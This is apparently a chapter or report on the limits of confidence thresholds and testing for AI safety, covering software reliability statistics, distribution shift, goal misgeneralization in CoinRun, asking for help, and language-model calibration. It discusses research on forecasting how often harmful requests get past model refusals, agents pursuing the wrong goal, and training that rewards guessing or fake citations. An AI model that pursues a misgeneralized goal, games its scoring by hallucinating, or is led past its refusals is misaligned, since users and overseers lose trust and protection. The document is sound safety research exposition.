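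Redundancy looks more promising, but how much it helps depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system has roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, that chance could be as high as about 1%.

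To test whether separately written programs fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one team's program fails, another's is more likely to fail too. Testing can expose these joint failures in mediocre systems, but it cannot rule them out in very reliable ones. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test will probably never show it.

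The same arithmetic applies when a developer adds a second check to a confidence threshold. If each misses one dangerous action in 1,000, the two together will miss one in a million only when the dangerous actions that get past the threshold are no more likely than other dangerous actions to get past the second check.

### What could supplement testing

Littlewood and Strigini also use Bayesian statistics, which combines an observer's prior belief with the test results. An observer who starts with almost no opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure. Someone who wants a 50% chance of surviving a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must essentially believe, before the test begins, that the system will last a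 million hours.

That belief would need its own evidence, such as the developer's track record. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n previous attempts, and the observer had no prior opinion about the method, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification can provide stronger evidence, but the proof may contain an error. It also applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong or incomplete. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are manageable only if engineers design the system with them in mind. Littlewood and Strigini expect a combination of track record, proof and testing to justify more confidence than any one of them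 alone, but still far less than the most demanding requirements call for.

They therefore also discuss designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Engineers can put critical functions into simple, separate subsystems and add independent safety mechanisms. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. For an AI system, this favours adding fallbacks and physical limits that keep a wrong action repairable, rather than raising the confidence threshold further.

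In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 retrospective in the newsletter *Safety Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt now lay with the simulation and the program that judges whether each result is correct. They also objected to readers attributing a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, and a protection program of a few lines is a very different case from an air traffic control network.

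*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, although its guidance acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### When the calculation itself may be flawed

A developer might instead calculate the risk from a theory of how the system works. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the result is only the probability of harm if the calculation is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument behind the figure is sound. Then

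P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is also 1 in 1,000. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had calculated one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to a physicist's remark that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had a chance of less than 10^−40 of causing a black-hole disaster.

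A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts make such mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

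Another example is a safety study of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, which put the risk that the collider would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The study's conclusion still held, because their corrected estimate was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year.

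That outcome depends on the most uncertain number in the formula, the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that we have very little idea what this risk is for the Large Hadron Collider. If it were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in their example would be only about two in a billion. The number should be larger for a system that often faces dangerous choices. Suppose an AI system rates an action as 99.9999% safe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model does not apply to this kind of situation. If one in ten such actions does harm when the model does not apply, the risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the one in a million that the system reports.

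If a risk is estimated at one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean a lower risk is therefore fair only for moderate estimates. Another objection is that the problem has no solution because no argument can be certain. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But the flaws may not be independent, since Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that people who work separately can still make the same mistake.

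The argument behind the report's figure could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues calculate that even if there were a 90% chance that the figure should stand, a 10% chance that the risk is one in a million would leave an overall risk of about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Estimating failures that testing has not shown

The rule of three uses only whether each trial ended in failure. Researchers can also look at a neural network's output probabilities and internal activity, and some have tried to use these to estimate how often rare failures occur.

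Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small language models with one, two or four layers. They chose tokens (words or word fragments) that a model would output for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. To learn the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each combination of model and input type. They limited the estimation methods to about 65,000 runs. By the rule of three, seeing no failures in that many runs would show only that failures are rarer than about one in 22,000.

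One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the target token more common, then weights them to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate can be accurate, but the method still has to find inputs that cause the rare output.

The other approach, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal activity just before the output for each of n ordinary inputs. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies in a direction that matters for the target token. It then combines every first part with every second part, producing n² artificial records, and counts how many would lead to the target token. From 65,000 real records, it produces more than four billion artificial ones.

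Wu and Hilton compared these methods with two simpler ones. The table converts the methods' squared errors for the four-layer model into a typical error factor, where 5 means the estimate is about five times too high or too low.

| Method | Has to find the rare output? | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | no | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the model's scores | no | 12 |
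| Quadratic logit decomposition | no | 9 |
| Importance sampling, one token position at a time | yes | 7 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | yes | 5 |

An error factor of 5 is useful when the true figure could lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude. But before scoring a method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates using the known probabilities of other rare tokens, which nobody would have for a real catastrophe. They also note that the experiment covers only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens are chosen independently, whereas the behaviour people worry about usually involves long texts or a series of actions.

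Quadratic logit decomposition also treats the two parts of each record as independent, although the procedure only makes them uncorrelated. This assumption is much like the one that failed for redundant software. Extra runs improved the method's estimates up to a point, after which they stayed worse than those from importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies the same problem over the same range of probabilities, explains that if the internal activity does not follow a joint bell curve, the parts can still depend on each other, which can bias the estimate.

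In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-size models from 2024. A model may refuse a dangerous request in a single test but still answer it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers therefore estimated the probability that each request draws out the harmful behaviour, then forecast how high that probability would be for the most effective request in a much larger set.

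The forecast relies on a pattern in p, the success probability of the most effective request. In its simplest form, the pattern is that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 requests works 0.1% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 1% of the time. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Two more falls of a third bring it to about 2.05, so the best of 100,000 requests should work about 13% of the time. In practice, the method fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

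Jones, Tong and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how effective the best one among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the requests, was too low 72% of the time. The better method's average error was a factor of about 50, or 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the factor-of-ten figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

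A forecast that a harmful request will work 13% of the time is a good reason to fix a model before release, but a forecast of one in a billion is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the formula from Ord and colleagues also applies to the extrapolation. Jones, Tong and colleagues assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the requests the model will receive in use, and that attackers do not adapt. If users discover a new way around the model's refusals, the ten highest probabilities from the old test set may be no help in predicting how well that method works.

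## Confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations

Tests show how a system behaves under test conditions, but in use it also encounters situations unlike any in its training. This difference is called distribution shift. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* lists errors caused by distribution shift. Neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. In 2018, a self-driving car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, partly because it could not identify a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

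A confidence threshold would catch such errors if confidence always dropped in unfamiliar situations. Often it stays high, and sometimes it rises.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much a system learns. After a million tosses of a fair coin, the best forecast for the next toss is still a 50% chance of heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data would reduce it. A bent coin may favour heads or tails. Before the first toss, the best forecast is again 50%, but a few hundred tosses would show which side the coin favours.

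Only epistemic uncertainty is a sign of unfamiliarity, and a single probability does not show whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. A screening network might report 50% because dense tissue hides part of the breast. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and training on more exams of the same kind would not reduce it. The network might also report 50% because it has never processed an exam from that type of scanner, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic and more training data could reduce it. Plaut argues that a system should defer risky decisions even when the uncertainty is aleatoric, because a supervisor may decide that the risk is worth taking.

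In both of these cases, the network's confidence is low, so a threshold can flag them. The threshold fails when the network's confidence is 99% for the exam from the new scanner.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of neural network can be almost fully confident about inputs very different from those it was trained on. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a network consists of such units and weighted sums, then as an input moves in one direction away from the training data, each of the network's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, follows a straight line that bends a limited number of times. After the last bend, each line stays straight forever.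 If one logit then rises faster than all the others, its lead grows without limit, and the network's confidence approaches 100%.

Suppose a network recommends a low or high dose of a drug based on one blood reading, x, and all the readings in its training data were between 2 and 8. Its logit for "low" is 0 and its logit for "high" is x − 5, so its confidence in "high" is e^(x − 5) / (1 + e^(x − 5)).

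| Reading | Confidence in "high dose" |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 8 (highest in training) | 95.3% |
| 15 | 99.995% |
| 25 | 99.9999998% |

A reading of 15 might come from a broken sensor, or from a disease that none of the training patients had. Yet with a threshold of 99.99%, the system would defer on every reading in its training range and act on its own only above about 14.2. Temperature scaling does not solve the problem, because dividing the logits by 2 only raises that cutoff from 14.2 to 23.4.

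With many inputs, the theorem applies in almost every direction away from the data. Its main condition, which Hein and colleagues consider very weak, is that no two logits have exactly the same slopes in the same region. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. It does not cover the transformers behind language models either, because their logits do not follow straight lines.

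Other designs avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, each training example has less influence on inputs that are farther from it, so the network assigns all answers about the same probability when an input is far from the data. Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary image classifiers on images of random noise and penalised them for confident answers. The classifiers became less confident about noise and about some unrelated sets of real images, while their accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

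### How calibration decays

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on pictures with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Stronger distortion made the classifiers less accurate and worsened their calibration. The lower accuracy alone would not have defeated a threshold if confidence had fallen by the same amount. Temperature scaling, tuned on clean pictures, kept the calibration error low under slight distortion, but the error rose considerably as the distortion increased.

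They also tested handwritten-digit classifiers on pictures from a different dataset, where no digit could be the right answer. Most methods still produced confident answers. These results are for small networks from 2019. Two years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that calibration decayed less under distribution shift in newer architectures.

### Ensembles and shared errors

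An ensemble, a group of networks that judge the same case, was the best calibrated method under strong distortion in the 2019 comparison.

1. Train several networks on the same data, starting each from different random values. Ovadia and colleagues used ten, but five gave most of the benefit.
2. Give the new case to all of them.
3. Average their probabilities to get the ensemble's confidence.
4. Check how far the networks disagree. If they all report 50%, the uncertainty is probably aleatoric. If some are sure of one answer and others are sure of another, it is epistemic.

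A common measure of disagreement uses entropy, which for two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit when the predicted probability is 50% and zero when it is 0 or 100%. The networks' disagreement is the entropy of their average probability minus the average of their individual entropies. The invented figures below are two networks' predicted probabilities of a tumour.

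| Exam | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense tissue | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| New scanner, networks differ | 99% | 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| New scanner, both miss a tumour | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the last row, the ensemble is as confident as either network alone, and nothing indicates that the scanner is new. Networks in an ensemble are likely to share errors like this because they learn from the same data by the same procedure. For example, ten networks trained on the chest X-rays that Jones and colleagues studied could all rely on the treatment tube and miss the same untreated patients.

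Perfect selective classification avoids this mistake because it requires agreement among a set of hypotheses that includes one that ignores the tube. An ensemble of ten models is a small sample of that set, and it contains only the kind of hypotheses that the training procedure tends to find.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to check whether the input itself is unusual. One widely used detector, Deep SVDD, works in four steps.

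1. Collect observations from the training environment.
2. Train a network to turn each observation into a point, so that all the points fit into the smallest possible sphere.
3. Choose a cut-off distance from the centre of the sphere, for instance one that only 1% of the training observations exceed.
4. In use, turn each new observation into a point and ask for help if its distance is above the cut-off.

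The cut-off sets the rate of false alarms on familiar inputs at about 1%. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they can't be used to estimate what share of those the detector will catch.

Zhen Fang and colleagues studied in 2022 when a detector can learn its task from familiar cases alone, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) develops the theory further. "Learnable" means that with more training data, the detector's error approaches that of the best classifier available to it, whatever unfamiliar cases it later meets. If π is the share of unfamiliar cases in use, this requires

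lowest total error = (1 − π) × lowest error on familiar cases + π × lowest error on unfamiliar cases.

The equation holds only if a single classifier can do about as well as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. If doing better on one means doing worse on the other, the best compromise depends on the unfamiliar cases, which the detector was not trained on.

In one setting, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is learnable according to the theorem only if the detector can choose from all possible classifiers, except possibly the one that rejects everything. Practical networks can represent only some classifiers, so this result gives them no guarantee.

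Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough for every problem, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount needed may depend on the problem. Several cases that are not learnable under the uniform standard are learnable under the weaker, non-uniform one. However, a developer relying on the weaker standard may be unable to tell in advance whether the available data are enough.

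### When the goal is ambiguous

An AI may notice that something is new without knowing what to do about it. Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a work surface with only mugs and ingredients on it. In use, it finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data is consistent with all three. Developers could add vases to the training, but they cannot include every object that might appear, so the robot will sometimes have to ask for help.

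*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the point more generally. For any condition that is true throughout training but false in use, such as "the product has not been released yet", we can define "saferous" as "safe while the condition is true, dangerous otherwise". Every safe response in training is also saferous, so the data fit both rules equally well. Training may still be unlikely to produce a saferous system, because learning methods favour some rules over others, but the rule they favour may not be the one the developers intended.

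*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues) gives a real example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still skilfully avoiding gaps and monsters.

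They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent loses its skill, for example because a change in contrast corrupts what it sees. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes a similar result in a maze game. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went there even when the cheese was elsewhere.

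A confidence threshold can easily miss such an error because the agent's confidence is about the wrong goal. An agent that has learned to run right may be very confident about its next move, and that move may well be the best way to reach the wall.

Asking for help can generalise badly too. Researchers tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model, on arithmetic expressions in which it had to ask for the values of unknown variables. According to *Institutional AI*, it also asked redundant questions when an expression had no variables. A system that asks many questions may therefore still be poor at recognising what it doesn't know.

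### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help would get a CoinRun agent to the coin. They trained one agent with the coin always on the right, and a second agent, which served as a trusted mentor, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold, the mentor chose the action for that step.

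The first five measures of uncertainty came from the agent's choice of actions. Two were the probability and raw score of its top-rated action, two were the same figures for the action it chose, and the fifth was the entropy over all actions. All five did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked for help at the coin and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. In CoinRun that only wastes time, but asking afterwards is useless if the first mistake is irreparable.

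The researchers then tried Deep SVDD on the game image and on the agent's internal representation of it. The second version was clearly better. But asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the five action-based measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many come early in the level, before the agent has gone wrong.

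To see whether a better rule was possible, the researchers trained two request rules directly on levels with the coin in random places, which a developer usually cannot do. Both did much better than every other method and better than the mentor on its own. With the rule based on the game image, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule based on the agent's internal representation, it asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. Under this second rule, the agent mostly asked near ledges, where the coin often was and where the mentor's jumps could lead to it.

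The likely explanation is that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. Running right had always been enough to get the reward during training, so the agent did not need to represent the coin separately. If so, a confidence score based only on that representation could not respond to the coin's position.

### Tests beyond CoinRun

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and simple confidence scores were significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten. A request rule trained in the test environment did substantially better than the best practical method in ten environments, so practical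 methods had a lot of room for improvement.

The study also offers a way to set a threshold without any examples of the new situation.

1. Train a weaker copy of the agent on only a few of the training tasks, so that the full set of tasks is unfamiliar to it.
2. Use the fully trained agent as the copy's mentor.
3. Choose the threshold that works best for this pair and use it for the real agent and its real mentor.

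Methods that used this procedure produced the best result in 14 of the 19 environments. But to make the copy about equally weak, Danesh and colleagues needed to know how badly the agent would do in the new situation. They left out environments where they could not make a suitable copy.

### A simple rule and its limit

In a follow-up to the CoinRun study, Pavel Czempin and colleagues let the mentor take over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The follow-up was still under submission when Plaut, one of its authors, described the results. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its top-rated action was too low. In the other, called Heuristic, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, the rule used as the random baseline in 2024. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level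 whether to ask.

Under Heuristic, the agent asks for help with the same probability at every step, whatever is happening in the game, so in effect it asks when a level takes too long. At 1% per step, the agent has a 40% chance of having asked by step 50 and an 87% chance by step 200. An agent that happens to reach the coin finishes early and often never asks, while one stuck at the wall almost certainly will. Asking at the start of a level wastes some requests on levels the agent would have completed anyway.

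Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because moving a small yellow coin is a subtler change than those that detection research usually studies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for such detectors, deals with sensor malfunctions, disturbances and slow changes in the environment. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels, whereas a broken camera changes the whole image.

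Robotics researchers have also used lack of progress as a warning sign. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses separate detectors for two kinds of failure. One is erratic movement, which can knock things over and needs a fast response. The other is consistent behaviour that makes no progress on the task, which only becomes apparent over time. A robot that skilfully pursues a harmful goal may not move erratically, and it may cause harm before anyone notices that its intended task is not getting done.

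Heuristic works in CoinRun, as Plaut points out, only because reaching the wall does no harm.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit a set of places in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order sometimes led the way, and the agent learned the wrong goal of following its partner. The researchers then paired the agent with a partner that visited the places in the worst possible order. An agent that follows such a partner collects penalties from the start, long before a rule based on elapsed time is likely to make it ask.

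For future work, Plaut proposes changing CoinRun so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. Asking for help at the wall would then be too late, so a useful detector would have to respond to the coin before the agent ran past it.

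## Whether language models know when to stop

The CoinRun agent's uncertainty could be measured only from the numbers in its network. A language model can also state its confidence as a percentage, and developers can ask it the same question several times. They can therefore set a threshold on token probabilities, stated percentages, or agreement among repeated answers. All three estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers have separately tested whether models hold back from harmful actions, by giving AI agents the option to quit.

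### Three sources of confidence

Before writing each token (a word or word fragment), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability of that letter can serve as its confidence. Longer answers are harder to score because the probability also depends on the wording. A model may assign nearly all its probability to one date but split it between "in 1932" and "1932".

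A developer can ask the model to end its answer with a stated percentage, such as "90% confident", which works for any kind of question. But the model generates this figure like any other text, and it need not match the token probabilities or the real error rate. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on human feedback were better calibrated in their stated percentages than in their token probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that the stated percentages were overconfident.

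A developer can measure how consistently a model answers by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the most common answer appears. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, so a rule that required agreement would have caught the guess. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, the model always answered 2 or 3 (the correct answer is 1), so at least one wrong answer came up five times or more. Repetition exposes random guessing, but it can miss an error that the model makes consistently, just as an ensemble can miss a mistake that all its members share.

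Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. It also requires a way to tell when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a method that Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, accounts for such differences in wording.

### What post-training does to calibration

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to give useful responses, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer or that a program can verify. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that pretrained models were well calibrated, but the one fine-tuned model they examined was not. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 likewise showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice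 questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but no longer did after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining favours calibration. A model's training score improves as it assigns more probability to the text that occurs. If it assigns too much or too little probability to a whole group of likely statements, multiplying those probabilities by the same factor would improve the score, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and does not correct the mismatch in this way.

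A model calibrated in this sense still hallucinates, meaning it produces plausible falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that this should happen even under ideal conditions. Birthdays, for example, follow no rule, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many are missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training can reduce such errors, but according to the 2023 paper it also makes the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues stress that a model need not hallucinate after post-training, because it can learn to answer "I don't know".

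Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, examined how much of the confidence signal remains after post-training. They gave 14 chat models five sets of multiple-choice questions, each with two wordings of the instructions, for about 600,000 prompts in total. For every answer, they recorded the probability of the letter the model chose.

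Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. But right answers tended to have higher confidence scores than wrong ones. The researchers measured this discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance. Unlike calibration, discrimination was strongly correlated with accuracy (r = 0.83).

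They also tested a confidence threshold. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost two. For each model, they chose the threshold that scored highest on 20 questions with known answers. The scores below are per 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Score without abstention | Score with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | −112.9 | −2.7 |
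| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | −25.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | 60.0 | 65.2 |

Falcon 7B's improvement requires almost no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since any model with a negative score can reach zero by never answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo's improvement is better evidence that the probabilities are useful, because its score was already slightly positive and rose well above zero.

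These thresholds were good enough to earn points on a test, but not to prevent catastrophes. Even if a model made no errors on 20 questions, its error rate could still be as high as about 15% by the rule of three. GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC means that if each right answer were paired with each wrong one, the wrong answer would have the higher confidence in about one in seven pairs. The study did not include pretrained models, so its conclusion that post-training harms calibration rests on a comparison with the 2022 results. The models it tested are also several generations old.

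### Why training rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine worked this way. The tenth could give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but under its scoring guide such an answer might still score lower than a flawed one. If two models know the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure will rank above the one that admits it doesn't know. Developers who optimise for these rankings will therefore end up with models that guess.

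Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions for each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right, answering beats abstaining if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which is the same as p > t.

With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would gain 0.6 points on average by guessing under the usual scoring, but would lose 0.6 under this one. At 80%, it would gain 0.2 and should answer. This is Chow's rule in another form, in which abstaining scores one point less than a right answer and an error scores 1/(1 − t) points less, where t is the target.

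Kalai and colleagues want each test's instructions to state the confidence target, because the best behaviour depends on it. A model that abstains below 90% confidence will do badly on a test with a target of 50%, and vice versa. If the target is stated, one model can adapt to every test. They also argue that the major benchmarks need to adopt this scoring, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little influence while the major benchmarks still reward guessing.

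The same scoring becomes impractical at the high thresholds needed when harm would be irreparable. At 99.99%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9,999 points, so a single error on a test of 6,000 questions would give a model a negative score even if it answered every other question correctly. Two equally reliable models could get very different scores by chance.

Incentives also only partly explain false answers. A model may give one because it lacks the knowledge or because its training rewarded it for not abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes doing so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind, but the honest replies differ.

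### Adding calibration to the reward

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as the benchmarks do. Damani and colleagues developed an alternative called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model states its confidence q along with its answer, and the reward is

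c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score. A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1 point, while a wrong one at 100% costs 1 point. A wrong answer at 0% earns nothing.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model maximizes this by stating its true chance of being right, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would not provide this second incentive, because a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers at 0% confidence.

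Damani and colleagues prove that not every scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score, whose penalties have no upper limit, brings the problem back. If a model reports its confidence accurately and its best answer has a 30% chance of being right, it would earn an average of −0.31 for that answer but 0 for one certain to be wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

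| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% | 53.3% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Ordinary reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 72% | 53.9% | 0.42 | 60% |
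| Ordinary reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 66% | 53.9% | 0.24 | 58% |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |

After ordinary training, the confidence percentages the model stated were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the same model's token probabilities separated the two better than any other method in the table, despite being poorly calibrated. This agrees with what Plaut and colleagues found. The calibration was poor because the model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so by the time it writes the answer down, it gives those tokens a probability close to 1.

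RLCR made the model's stated percentages much more informative and barely reduced its accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a percentage, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

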